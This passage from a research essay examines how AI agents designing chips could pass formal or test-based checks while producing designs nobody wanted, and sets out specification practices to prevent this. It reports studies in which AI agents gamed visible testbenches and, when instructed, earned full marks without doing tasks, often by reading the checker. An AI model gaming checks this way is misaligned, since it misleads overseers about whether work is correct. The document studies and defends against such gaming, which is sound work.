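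The nearest documented case involves simulation, not formal verification. In nine problems, the tests contradicted the descriptions, and the design system MAGE passed seven more of these when it could see the tests than when it couldn't. Whether this was gaming depends on whether the user wanted what the descriptions said or what the tests required. If the, user wanted what the descriptions said, those seven designs are wrong, and MAGE produced them because a flawed check rewarded them.

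*Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk in NVIDIA's HORIZON system. An AI agent edits a design, runs the checks, reads the simulator's messages and tries again until the design passes. Across several public benchmarks, the pass rate rose from 47.8% after the first round to 100%, excluding one defective task. Completing partly written RTL took 82 rounds, starting from a pass rate of 3.2%.

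Yu and colleagues warn that an agent with this much feedback may fit its design to the visible tests instead of the specification, and that existing benchmarks generally cannot detect this. They do not report an example. But HORIZON's benchmarks include RTLLM, whose testbenches miss many faults, so some of HORIZON's passing designs could have undetected errors.

Shi and Gao (2025) present *EARL*, a method for training models to write Verilog. They criticize an earlier reward that measured how closely the code's structure resembled a reference, because a model can raise that score without making the circuit work any better. Their own reward checks syntax, then the circuit's inputs and outputs, then its function.

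*Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (2026) applies a formal check for the same reason. AI agents rewrite ABC, an open-source synthesis program, to make it produce better circuits. A faulty rewrite could damage a circuit in a way that makes it look smaller or faster, and the search would then favour the fault. The system runs an equivalence check after every change, before it measures any improvement. The specification is the complete logical function of the original circuit, so far fewer wrong designs can pass than if the check used a short list of properties.

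Even an equivalence check can reward the wrong thing if the task is not simply to produce a working circuit. In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether AI agents can understand chips that somebody else designed. They considered asking for RTL equivalent to a given layout, but software can now extract a netlist from the layout. An agent could submit that netlist unchanged and get full marks on an equivalence check. Like the farm program, the copy would be correct but would not show whether the agent understood the chip. Each task therefore requires something the layout does not contain, such as a driver or a repaired netlist, and is admitted only if a copied netlist scores zero.

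In their pilot runs, rewording one task cut the share of an agent's actions spent analysing the netlist from 33% to 2%. The agent instead wrote a model of the circuit from its specification and compared the model with the circuit in simulation. It passed six of nine valid runs with the original wording and three of five with the new wording, so the change in method was not apparent from the pass rates.

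## Would AI chip designers exploit specification gaps? The argument and its objections

A proof that a design meets its specification is valid no matter who or what produced the design. Some researchers conclude that people can safely use an AI system they do not trust, as long as a reliable program checks its output. Others expect the specification to be the weak point, especially when the AI system also has a reason to make the design cheap.

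### The case for trusting checked designs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest version of the case. To control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any task, they would require it to supply a proof of safety with each program it writes or action it recommends. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python, short enough for people to read and test thoroughly. Greater intelligence doesn't help an AI fool the checker, because a false theorem has no proof.

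Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." People can therefore check the proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them", whether or not the AI's goals match what its developers intended. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that won't run any program without a suitable proof, so their plan depends on chips that do what people intended.

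*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods that combine three parts. A world model describes how the AI's output affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both. The guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". This suits chip design well, because engineers can run an equivalence check on RTL without knowing how an AI system produced it.

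In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and finding the proof "the two really hard steps". They left the specification to people, with AI assistance. AI systems have since become far better at both steps, as the 6.5 million lines of machine-written proof about Signal's software show, so a larger share of the remaining risk now depends on the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to specify a problem without leaving "a substantial gap between what was specified and what was intended". They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop tracking what people want once someone optimizes for it. A specification may therefore have to be more accurate for a strong optimizer than for a weak one.

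### Dickson's objection and a reply

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers verified that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but had no proof that the lander would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in its proof, without manufacturing defects or hidden changes. AI may help with proofs, but Dickson sees little sign that it will soon solve the harder problems of modelling and specification.

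One reader replied that Dickson had attacked more ambitious proposals than researchers had made. For example, Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years, but Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

Chip logic is more like the lander's software than like the landing, because engineers design circuits to behave like their logical models, and for most purposes the circuits do. The objection about specifications therefore applies to chips in full, while the objection about the physical world applies mainly to effects that those models omit, such as power use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

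Nora Ammann, who contributed to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, answered Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing in part that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Chip designers can use the same approach for speed by assuming that every gate is as slow as it could be and showing that signals still arrive in time. This approach works less well for protecting secrets, because a leak depends on differences between two runs. A model that allows each operation a wide range of delays may be accurate but too loose to rule out a leak.

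Ammann also proposes proving that a solution is the only correct one. An AI system could then only give that answer or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit of information. Ammann wants to stop an AI from hiding messages or harmful effects in its answers, but the same proof would also prevent gaming, because the AI would have only one answer it could give.

The arbiter shows how far this idea works for circuits. Property P1 allows 81 designs without registers, so choosing among them conveys up to log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits. Properties P1 to P4 together allow only one, so the choice conveys none. But a "design" here means a truth table, and many arrangements of gates produce the same table. These arrangements differ in delay and power use, so an optimizer still has a great deal of choice.

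A commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. That is too strong for chips, since Intel's engineers did so for more than 2,700 microinstructions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, supports using AI to build formally verified software and tools, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

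### The argument for concern

The argument that AI chip designers will exploit specification gaps, with serious results, combines four claims:

- Specifications used in practice allow designs that nobody wanted.
- AI systems will find some of these designs, and cost targets will favour them.
- Later tests and human review will miss some of them.
- Faults in finished silicon are hard to undo.

All four must hold for the same design, so a good safeguard against any one of them can prevent the harm. None of them requires an AI system that intends harm. This distinguishes gaming from deliberate sabotage, which is the subject of detection research such as *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021).

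### How much freedom a reference model leaves

Engineers can often avoid relying on an incomplete list of properties by requiring a new design to be equivalent to one they already trust. Zheng and colleagues describe this as the more common way to combine language models with equivalence checking. Some researchers have trained a model to predict whether two designs are equivalent, but its predictions can only filter candidates, which still need a proof.

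*ARES* (Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an optimizer can work under this rule. A language model edits a design to reduce the product of its area, power and delay. Each edited version must match the original on 10,000 random inputs and pass a formal equivalence check. A commercial program then synthesizes it, and the system keeps it only if the product has fallen. On three test designs, this reduced the product by 22 to 28% with Claude Opus 4.6 and by 18 to 34% with GPT-5.5. The system therefore found substantial savings even though it could not change what the circuits computed.

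A trusted reference also lets designers work on correctness and optimization separately. *FormalRTL* suggests using its verified but unoptimized RTL as the reference for later optimization.

The reference a circuit is checked against determines how much freedom remains in its timing. A software model has no clock, so a circuit can match its results while taking a different number of cycles for different inputs. The short-cut multiplier, which finishes early when an operand is zero, would pass a check against such a model but fail a cycle-by-cycle comparison with a multiplier that always takes eight cycles.

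Neither comparison covers power. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026), four AI agents take turns reducing a design's power use by stopping the clock in parts that do not need it. Each accepted version must pass an equivalence check, use less power than the last, meet its timing target and add no more than 10% to the original area. As with POET, a design can meet these rules even if its power use depends on secret data.

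Some circuits contain extra logic to limit what power measurements reveal about secret values. Masking, for example, combines those values with random ones. *PoSyn* (2025) warns that synthesis tools may remove such logic because it looks redundant. An AI agent rewarded for saving area would also have a reason to remove it, and the smaller circuit could still pass an equivalence check.

The equivalence check also depends on how engineers set it up. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014) reports many false alarms when engineers did not restrict the inputs to valid ones. Restricting the inputs removes these false alarms, but restrictions that are too strict also hide real differences. The meaning of the RTL is not completely settled either. *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog* (Lööw, 2025) found that the standard defining Verilog contradicts both itself and common practice.

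New kinds of circuit may have no exact reference. Cuyckens and colleagues also optimized a unit that multiplies and adds numbers in a compact format for AI calculations. They replaced the equivalence proof with an accuracy test, in which every result on 100,000 random blocks of data per format had to stay within a 0.1% error limit. The search reduced the unit's combined cost by an average of 72%, far more than on the designs that needed a proof. The looser check may not explain the difference, because they chose this unit for its large known potential for improvement. But the test has about a 90% chance, in any one format, of missing a fault that affects only one block in a million.

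### What keeps synthesis tools safe

Optimizers have exploited unspecified cases in chip designs for decades, usually without harm. Synthesis programs look for situations in which a value does not matter, called don't-cares, and use them to simplify the circuit. *Simulation-Guided Boolean Resubstitution* (2020) defines three types, which the arbiter can illustrate:

- An external don't-care is an input for which the designers accept any output. If they declare that the devices never make requests together, the tool can simplify "g2 = r2 and not r1" to "g2 = r2".
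- A satisfiability don't-care is a combination of internal signals that cannot occur. The arbiter never turns on both grants, so a later circuit that tests whether exactly one is on can test whether either is on, which takes a simpler gate.
- An observability don't-care is a case in which a signal cannot affect the output. While the first device has the bus, the second device's data has no effect on it, so the tool can let the circuit compute any value there.

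The last two types follow from the circuit itself, so using them does not change what the circuit does. Only external don't-cares let the tool choose the output, and designers have to specify them. In Verilog, they do this by assigning the value X, as *I'm Still in Love with My X* explains. Everywhere else, the RTL determines the output.

By contrast, an AI agent that works from a list of properties may do anything that no property forbids, including things that nobody considered. For example, if the specification consists of P1 and P2, a synthesis tool that starts from the original arbiter will still preserve its behaviour in all four input cases, but the agent can choose any of the 24 designs that satisfy both properties.

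Engineers also check a synthesis tool's output with a separate program, and they have many chances to notice the tool's faults because they use it on many designs. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) points out that these tools do have bugs, so the precautions are needed. An AI agent may make an edit that nobody has tried before, so its record on earlier designs is weaker evidence about the next one than a synthesis tool's record is.

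Even freedom that designers grant on purpose can cause errors. Verification Academy's *Confidence in the Face of the Unknown* warns that a finished chip can behave differently from its simulation, because simulators treat X as an unknown value while synthesis tools treat it as a don't-care, which they can set either way. Suppose an engineer sets g1 to X when both devices make requests, and another block uses "if g1" to connect the first device and otherwise connects the second. Verilog simulators treat an unknown "if" condition as false, so the simulation always connects the second device. The synthesis tool may set g1 to true, in which case the chip will connect the first. If the software works only with the second device, that chip will fail even though the design passed simulation.

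An AI agent can work under the same constraints as a synthesis tool. The agent in ARES does this for most of its designs, because each version has to match the original RTL. An agent loses that protection if it works only from properties, or if it can add its own assumptions or don't-cares.

### Whether AI systems will look for the gaps

The random search that found a useless arbiter used no knowledge of arbiters. A language model is trained on text about them and will normally start with a sensible design, so it may produce far fewer designs that fit the specification but defeat its purpose. This is a good reason to expect less gaming from capable models than from blind search, but it doesn't rule gaming out, since models in the experiments described earlier gamed formal and informal checks even when they could describe the intended task. Tan adds that automatic filters can catch a program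 that alters its specification but cannot fully detect a specification that was too weak from the start.

The incentive to exploit gaps also depends on how targets such as circuit area are set. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because there is then nothing to gain from optimizing further. A formal check can be satisfied completely because a design either passes or fails, but an instruction to make the circuit as small as possible cannot, because a smaller circuit always scores better. A fixed limit, such as the 10% area allowance in the clock-gating study, gives an agent no reason to shrink the design further once it is within the limit.

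Slow evaluation also limits how many designs a search can try. Yu and colleagues say that measuring the effects of a change can take days or weeks for large designs. In the previous section's hypothetical example, choosing from 25 passing designs instead of 100 would cut the chance of a wrong one from 86% to 39%. Slow evaluation therefore reduces the risk, but companies have strong reasons to speed it up, for example by screening designs with quick estimates.

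### Whether later checks would find the fault

A design that passes its formal checks still goes through other tests. Engineers simulate the whole chip and often emulate it by loading the design into reprogrammable hardware. Emulation runs much faster than simulation, sometimes fast enough to start an operating system and run real programs. Engineers then test the first manufactured chips. Real software is a demanding test because programmers don't base it on the chip's formal properties. An arbiter that never served the second device would fail as soon as a program tried to use that device.

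If the checks are independent, few faults escape all of them. Suppose simulation, emulation and tests of the first chips each catch 70% of the faults that reach them. Of 1,000 faults, about 27 would escape (1,000 × 0.3³). But suppose 200 of the 1,000 violate a requirement that is missing from all three checks. All 200 would escape, along with about 22 of the other 800, for a total of 222. More thorough checks would barely reduce that total unless somebody added the missing requirement.

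Other tests catch some flaws that formal proofs miss, but not all. In Intel's Core i7 project, they caught all five bugs that the proofs were known to have missed, though that count excludes any bugs nobody found. Spectre went unnoticed for years because the usual functional tests compare results and do not look for leaks.

Checks that appear independent can also miss the same bugs. *The Dangers of Living with an X* (Turpin, ARM, 2003) warned that RTL simulation can hide bugs involving X and that engineers often configure equivalence checkers to ignore X values. Simulating the netlist could expose these bugs, but companies were replacing that step with equivalence checking, which could miss them when configured this way.

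When one AI system writes the RTL, the properties and the tests, it can misread the requirement the same way in all three. Human reviewers are more likely to catch this if they start from the original requirement, but they will have less time for each design if AI systems produce many more designs.

### Whether engineers could repair it

Engineers can repair some faults after sale by updating the microcode on processors that allow it or by loading a corrected design onto an FPGA. Software can also work around a known fault. For example, if an arbiter can leave one device waiting forever, the other device's driver could pause between requests.

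Repair is less useful for specification gaps than for ordinary bugs, because somebody has to notice the problem first. Users complain when a chip gives wrong answers, but they may see no sign that it is leaking secrets. An update can stop future leaks but cannot recover secrets that have already leaked.

A specification can omit the ability to make repairs. Designers sometimes add switches that let software turn off a risky feature. These switches take up area and do nothing in normal use. An agent required to preserve the original RTL's behaviour must keep them, but an agent that starts from a list of properties may leave them out if no property covers them.

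### Which designs are most exposed

The table ranks three designs by how much room their usual specifications leave for an unwanted result. The ranking is a judgement based on the cases above, not on measured failure rates.

| Design | What engineers can compare it with | What may remain open | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer adder | The exact sum for every pair of inputs | Delay and power use | Low |
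| Cache controller | Rules for which data each read must return | Waiting times, rare sequences of events and leaks through timing | Medium |
| Novel accelerator | An approximate software model, or a specification written for the project | Accuracy on untested data, and requirements nobody has recognized yet | High |

Everyone agrees on what an integer adder should do, and an equivalence checker can cover every input. An AI system can therefore redesign one with little risk of a wrong sum. A redesign is riskier if the adder handles secret keys, because its power use may reveal something about them.

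Engineers can state precisely that a cache controller must return the right data. They cannot simply require its timing to be constant, which leaves room for leaks like the one from the 17-line edit to RocketChip. Including a two-run check considerably reduces the risk of such leaks.

With a novel accelerator, the team may still be working out what it wants while the AI system designs the circuit. An error limit can also allow a circuit that may be unsuitable for long calculations. Suppose each result may be off by 0.1%, and a cheaper circuit always rounds down by that amount. If software adds up 1,000 positive results of similar size, the total will also be 0.1% too low. A circuit whose errors were equally likely to be high or low would pass the same test, but its errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.003% in the total.

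A cache controller may deserve more checking than an accelerator, even though the controller's specification is more complete, because its flaws could do more harm. A leak in the controller could affect every program on millions of processors. If an accelerator makes a language model slightly less accurate, its owner may notice and correct for it in software.

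## Specification practices that guard against verified but wrong designs

Few designs have a reference as clear as an integer adder's. Engineers can bring other designs closer to that standard by testing and improving the specification before anyone relies on it, and by limiting what the designer, human or AI, can see and change.

### Instruction sets that a computer can run

An instruction set is worth specifying carefully because many processors share it, so one correction helps them all. Reid (2016), in *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture*, describes a five-year project at Arm to turn more than 6,000 pages of manuals into specifications that a computer can run. Much of the material was pseudocode that Arm's engineers had written for human readers. Making it consistent enough to run meant changing about 12% of the lines, mostly to correct small slips.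 Some parts existed only in English, including the basic cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving to the next, whose description was scattered across the manual.

Reid then tested the specification as if it were a processor. Arm's test suite for its 64-bit architecture contains over 11,000 programs, which execute more than 2.5 billion instructions. One failure revealed that the pseudocode and the English text disagreed. Arm's simulator followed the English text, and somebody had changed the test to match the simulator. The architects confirmed that the pseudocode was right, even though the text, simulator and test all agreed with one another.

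Arm next checked processors against the specification. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which a tool translates the specification into Verilog. For each class of instruction, a model checker then tests whether the registers change as the specification requires when the instruction takes effect. The checker can run any instructions beforehand, so it searches for sequences that interfere with one another. In one unreleased processor, an instruction could read its input from the wrong place if it followed a conditional instruction whose condition was false. The shortest sequence that exposed the fault was five instructions long, and the checker found it within two minutes.

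Arm applied the method to eight processors and found bugs in all of them. The method reduces the risk of missing or mistaken properties because they come from the official specification and cover nearly every instruction. Most processors needed about 2,500 lines of extra code to connect their internal registers to the specification. But the proofs are bounded, and they leave floating-point arithmetic and the memory system to other methods. Arm had shown for only some of the processors that instructions are never lost, duplicated or reordered.

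### Checking the specification itself

An executable specification describes what a processor does, but it is a poor way to express what must never happen. In *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, Reid (2017) warns that an extension to the architecture could break a basic guarantee without anybody noticing. Reid therefore wrote roughly 60 short properties of the specification for Arm's v8-M microcontrollers, many of them based on English rules in the manual. One concerns lockup, a state in which the processor stops because it cannot report a fault. The processor may leave lockup only through a reset, a debugger or a more urgent exception. Reid then used a solver to try to prove each property for every step the specification allows.

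In *Who Guards the Guards?*, Reid (2017) reports 12 bugs in the formal part of the specification and nine problems in the English, even though the specification had already been tested extensively. Two of the bugs affected security. In the more serious one, a processor without the security extensions in one case treated memory accesses as secure, when it should have treated them all as non-secure. One English rule had been true of the previous architecture and nobody had updated it, much like the outdated flag behaviour in Intel's Core i7 project.

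These bugs had not reached Arm's processors, because the designers also had the English text and large test suites. An AI agent working only from the formal part of the specification would have had neither, and its design could have contained the same mistakes and still passed formal verification. Arm has since fixed all 12 bugs.

The validation was incomplete. Of 315 proof attempts, 299 succeeded, three failed and 13 ran out of time. Seven of the unfinished proofs concerned invariants, which the other proofs assume are true at the start of each step. Reid therefore describes the proofs as not yet sound, although they were still useful for finding bugs.

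When a rule was unclear, Reid typically wrote several formal versions of it, checked which ones the specification satisfied, and asked the architects whether the version that passed was what they meant. Without that last step, the chosen version would only have described what the specification already did.

### The RISC-V model and its older rival

RISC-V has an official formal specification written in a language called Sail. According to RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA*, engineers can run it as a simulator, translate it for several proof assistants and measure how much of it a set of tests exercises. A version for formal hardware tools is still in progress.

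*Sail-RISC-V and Spike for RISC-V Vector* (Schlägl, Ruep and Große, 2026) compared the Sail model with Spike, the older simulator that Verkor's design agent used as its reference, on about 162,000 test cases for vector instructions, which operate on many numbers at once. The two models disagreed on 0.23% of the tests that used only valid instructions and 3.73% of those that included invalid ones. In most of the disagreements on tests with invalid instructions, Sail executed an instruction that Spike rejected. Schlägl and colleagues suspect that the Sail model is missing some of the rules that forbid such instructions.

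They confirmed two kinds of bug in Sail. It stopped with an error on some valid uses of one instruction, and it failed to set a flag that warns software of an out-of-range result after certain subtractions. The percentages count test cases, not separate faults, and all 207 cases in which only the results differed came from four instructions. Even so, a processor verified to match this version of Sail exactly would be wrong, because it would also fail to set the flag after those subtractions.

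Comparing two models takes little effort once both exist, but it cannot reveal a mistake they share. The Sail model also does not cover timing. RISC-V International lists the constant-timing guarantee among the supported features with the note "no impact on model", so timing leaks need a separate check.

### Keeping the designer away from the specification

A shared misreading is less likely when someone other than the designer writes the properties, but only if that person describes the requirement differently. Many English rules in Arm's manual repeated the pseudocode almost line by line, and Reid found them of little use because they were likely to contain the same mistakes. Reid instead looked for broad statements about the whole processor, such as the conditions for leaving lockup.

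*Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors*, a paper from the verification company Axiomise, offers some evidence that a fresh set of properties helps. It reports that Axiomise, using its own set, found bugs in processor cores that had already been verified and taped out. Axiomise sells those properties, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and the original teams might have found some of the same bugs by looking again.

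Completely separating verifiers from designers is rarely practical. At Arm, writing the code that connects a processor's registers to the specification took a lot of work with the processor's designers. A reasonable compromise is to let verifiers ask designers where the chip stores a value, but not what the value should be.

File permissions can stop an AI agent from changing how its design is checked. The agent can submit RTL but cannot edit the properties, assumptions, depth limits or reporting scripts. SystemVerilog also allows assumptions inside the RTL, so the checking system should reject any that the agent adds. If the agent finds a real mistake in an assumption, it needs a way to report it to someone who can approve a change. This slows the work, but without it the agent could decide which inputs its own design has to handle.

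In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a similar separation on 102 software tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which agents work at a command line. They told the agent, Claude Opus 5, to seek full marks without doing the task, and copied only its expected outputs into a separate workspace for grading. Separation cut the agent's success rate from 69.9% of attempts to 30.1%. When the agent could read the checker's code, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 96.1%. Separation prevents tampering with the checker but does not close gaps in what the checker tests.

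### Properties held back until the end

A team can hide some formal properties and their counterexamples from the optimizing agent, and check those properties only on the final design. The agent should still receive every requirement in English, because it would be unfair to fail it on a requirement it was never given.

Hidden checks make it harder to fit a design to a faulty test. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, hiding the testbenches cut the number of defective problems that MAGE passed from 23 to 11, but MAGE also passed eight fewer sound problems.

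In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tried the same idea on 20 short programs, 16 of them wrong. A checker that used only visible tests and accepted printed text as an answer passed all 16 wrong programs. A stricter checker with hidden tests rejected all 16 and accepted the four correct programs. Ray chose those 16 programs to illustrate known weaknesses, so the result shows how hidden tests help but not how often they do.

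A hidden property is more useful for warning the team of a problem than for filtering out wrong designs. In the earlier hypothetical search, the cheapest of 100 passing designs had an 86% chance of being wrong. Suppose the team has one more property that would reject 80% of the wrong designs and none of the right ones.

| When the team checks the extra property | Right design accepted | Wrong design accepted | Design rejected |
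|---|---|---|---|
| On every candidate during the search | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Only on the final design | 14% | 17% | 69% |

Using the property throughout the search gives a better chance of a right design, but a third of the time the team gets a wrong one with no sign of trouble. If the team holds the property back and then checks the chosen design against it, the design will probably fail, which reveals a gap in the visible specification. The team can then find and repair the gap. If it ignores this warning and takes the next cheapest design until one passes, the chance of a wrong result returns to about a third.

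The calculation assumes that the search does not learn from its failures. A model that trains on the checker's verdicts may adapt to every property it is checked against, which is another reason to withhold some properties. Once the agent receives a property's counterexample, that property is no longer hidden, and the team has to write a new one. Hidden properties can also cover only requirements that someone has thought of.

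### Building a design in proved steps

Li and colleagues' system derives a circuit from a formal contract in small proved steps, which they call refinements. A new version of the design may replace the old one only if the old version allowed everything the new one can do. If this holds at every step, the finished circuit satisfies the contract.

In the example, the contract requires that the greatest common divisor of registers a and b never change. The first step reduces this to the condition that if the divisor is right at the start of a single clock cycle, it must be right at the end. The model then divides the problem into three cases, a > b, a < b and a = b, and the proof tool confirms that no case is missing. For a > b, the model proposes replacing a with a − b. The tool proves that this preserves the divisor and reduces a + b, so the circuit makes progress towards an answer.

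Suppose the model had required a + b to shrink in every cycle. The sum can't shrink once a and b are equal, because the registers already hold the answer. The tool would return a counterexample at that step, and the system would go back and try another decision.

Deriving the circuit in small steps gives the same guarantee as a single proof of the finished circuit, but it exposes mistakes earlier and records why each line of RTL exists. For example, an agent deriving the original arbiter from P1 and P2 would have to record a decision to favour the first device when both make requests. An architect reading that entry might ask how long the second device could wait. But small steps cannot fix a contract as weak as P1 alone.

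The method can also help expose missing requirements. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had the model list the behaviours that each contract left open and produce five varied designs. For the problems with ambiguous descriptions, at least two of the five designs behaved differently from each other. This test is similar to the completeness check and takes less work, but it is less thorough because all five designs may happen to behave the same way even when a requirement is missing.

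Without access to the testbenches, the system passed only one more of the sound problems than a single request to the same model, Gemini 4 Argon. It used about 13 times as many tokens as the single request (2.6 million against 0.2 million), though fewer than MAGE. On these small problems, the benefit was therefore the proof and the record rather than a higher pass rate. The system cannot yet build some kinds of storage, and engineers have to split designs with several clocks into parts. It also does not yet optimize power, performance or area, so nobody has tested it under optimization pressure, when specification gaps are most dangerous.

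### Repairing the checker before optimization

An optimizer has less to exploit if the team first finds and fixes weaknesses in the checker. *SpecRL*, which trains models to write specifications for existing programs, includes one such fix in its reward. A specification earns 0.20 if the annotated program compiles, 0.30 more if the verifier proves it, and up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong outputs. An empty specification such as "true" would earn 0.50 because it is always provable, while a serious attempt that failed verification would earn only 0.20. The researchers therefore give trivial specifications no reward, and they also give none for added assumptions.

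One way to test a specification is to run the program, alter its output, and check whether the specification rejects the altered results. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5, so a good specification should reject 3, 14 and 100. The specification "the result is at least as large as every number in the list" rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100.

With eight attempts per program, a 7-billion-parameter model produced a provable specification for 16.8% of programs, up from 11.2%, but most programs still had none. Its specifications rejected 27.0% of wrong outputs, up from 21.4%. The 58,256 tests cost only about $250 to create, while training four models took about 3,160 GPU-hours. The tests take their expected outputs from the program itself, so they cannot show that the program is wrong.

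Ray tested the checker by giving it many answers known to be wrong, a technique called fuzzing. An initial checker for mathematical answers accepted 100 of 120 wrong ones. Ray then measured the effect of each repair separately. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number accepted to 28, a test for contradictory answers made no difference, and a stricter comparison of numbers eliminated the remaining 28.

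A stricter checker can also be less useful. One open-source mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. Another accepted none but could interpret only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for the first. A third tool, for structured data, rejected all 80 faulty inputs only because it could not read any of them, so its perfect score resembles a vacuous pass.

Chip designers can also test a complete checking system by submitting an arbiter that never grants anything, along with several arbiters known to be good, and confirming that the system rejects the first and accepts the others. Mutation analysis usually tests only the properties, while submitting whole designs also tests the scripts and settings around them.

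Checkers for AI agents often need strengthening. Zeng and colleagues gave three leading models 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and asked them to find ways to earn full marks without doing the work. The models succeeded in 409 tasks, or 22%. Because the models were told to cheat, this rate measures how weak the checkers were, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

To repair such checkers, Zeng and colleagues had one AI agent attack each checker and another propose a correction. They accepted a correction only if a reviewer agreed that it preserved the task, known good solutions still passed, and a fresh agent could solve the task honestly. The attacker then tried again. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs, on the same 102 tasks as before.

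| Checker | Honest attempts that pass | Cheating attempts that pass | Cheating attempts that pass when the model can read the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate workspace only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, without the three tests | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| One repair, with the three tests | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Repeated attacks and repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

A single repair without the three tests blocked more cheating but also rejected more honest work. Repeated repairs were better at blocking cheating and still accepted most honest solutions. Even then, a model that could read the checker cheated successfully in 63.1% of its attempts, so a team has reason to keep the checker's details hidden even after repairing it.

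These tasks involve software tests rather than hardware proofs, but the same method of repair should work for hardware specifications, especially the rule that every tightened specification must still accept designs engineers know are good.

### A record of what the proof leaves out

A sign-off record is a document that engineers complete before they approve a design for manufacture. It can prevent a buyer or another team from reading more into a proof than the proof establishes. For the cruder arbiter, which grants every request, a useful record would look like this:

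| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Property proved | P1: the two grants are never both true |
| Assumption | The devices never make requests at the same time; the device team is responsible |
| Depth | All cycles, since the circuit has no registers |
| Unverified parts | The wires between the devices and the arbiter |
| Excluded effects | Signal delays and power use |

A team that later attached a different device would know which condition to check. Engineers can also turn the assumption into a property of the devices, so that a checker either proves it or finds a violation. Li and colleagues do this when they divide a circuit into parts and let one part assume what another guarantees.

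Reid and colleagues kept parts of such a record while using ISA-Formal at Arm. They tracked which parts of a processor the method did not check and made sure that another method covered those parts. They also kept a list of temporary assumptions, one for each known bug, so that the checker could find other faults instead of reporting the same one again. When the designers fixed a bug, the engineers removed its assumption and reran the check. If an assumption were left in place, the final proof would exclude the situation that had failed, so sign-off should require an explanation for every assumption still on the list.

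To simplify the checks on floating-point instructions, they also considered only a few input values, such as 0, 1 and infinity. They applied this limit only to the properties about floating-point results, whereas an ordinary assumption would have applied it to every property. The other checks therefore still covered all inputs.

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, a supplier that develops a chip without knowing which vehicle will use it must state its assumptions about that use, and the company that installs the chip must confirm them. DO-254, which covers aircraft electronics, requires engineers to trace verification results to requirements and calls for independent verification of the most critical functions. A chip team could use the documents it writes for these standards to also record the depth of its proofs and the effects they exclude.

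Keeping the record takes little work compared with the proofs, and tools could fill in much of it automatically. Nobody has published a measurement of how many faults the record prevents. It helps only if people repeat its conditions when they describe the proof, which Viper's promoters did not do. It also includes only the exclusions that somebody recognized.

### Which errors remain

The table matches the practices to the six ways a design can pass a valid proof and still be wrong. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above. Missing properties and omitted effects are the hardest to guard against, because someone must first notice that they need to be specified.

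| Source of error | Most useful practices | What can still get through | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing property | Tested instruction set specifications, independent authors, hidden properties, varied designs from one contract | Requirements that nobody has recognized | Moderate for instruction sets, weak for new kinds of design |
| Mistaken property | Comparison of separate specifications, independent authors, known good and bad designs | A misreading that everyone shares | Moderate |
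| Assumption that excludes real inputs | Assumptions the agent cannot edit, proof of each assumption on the neighbouring block, sign-off record | Later uses that break the assumption | Moderate |
| Vacuous pass | Vacuity detection, no reward for trivial specifications, known bad designs | Cases that engineers wrongly dismiss as harmless | Strong |
| Effect that the model omits | Leakage contracts for timing, sign-off record | Power use and effects that nobody has listed | Weak |
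| Proof with limited reach | Refinement in proved steps, sign-off record of depth and unverified parts | Faults in large systems and in connections between blocks | Moderate |
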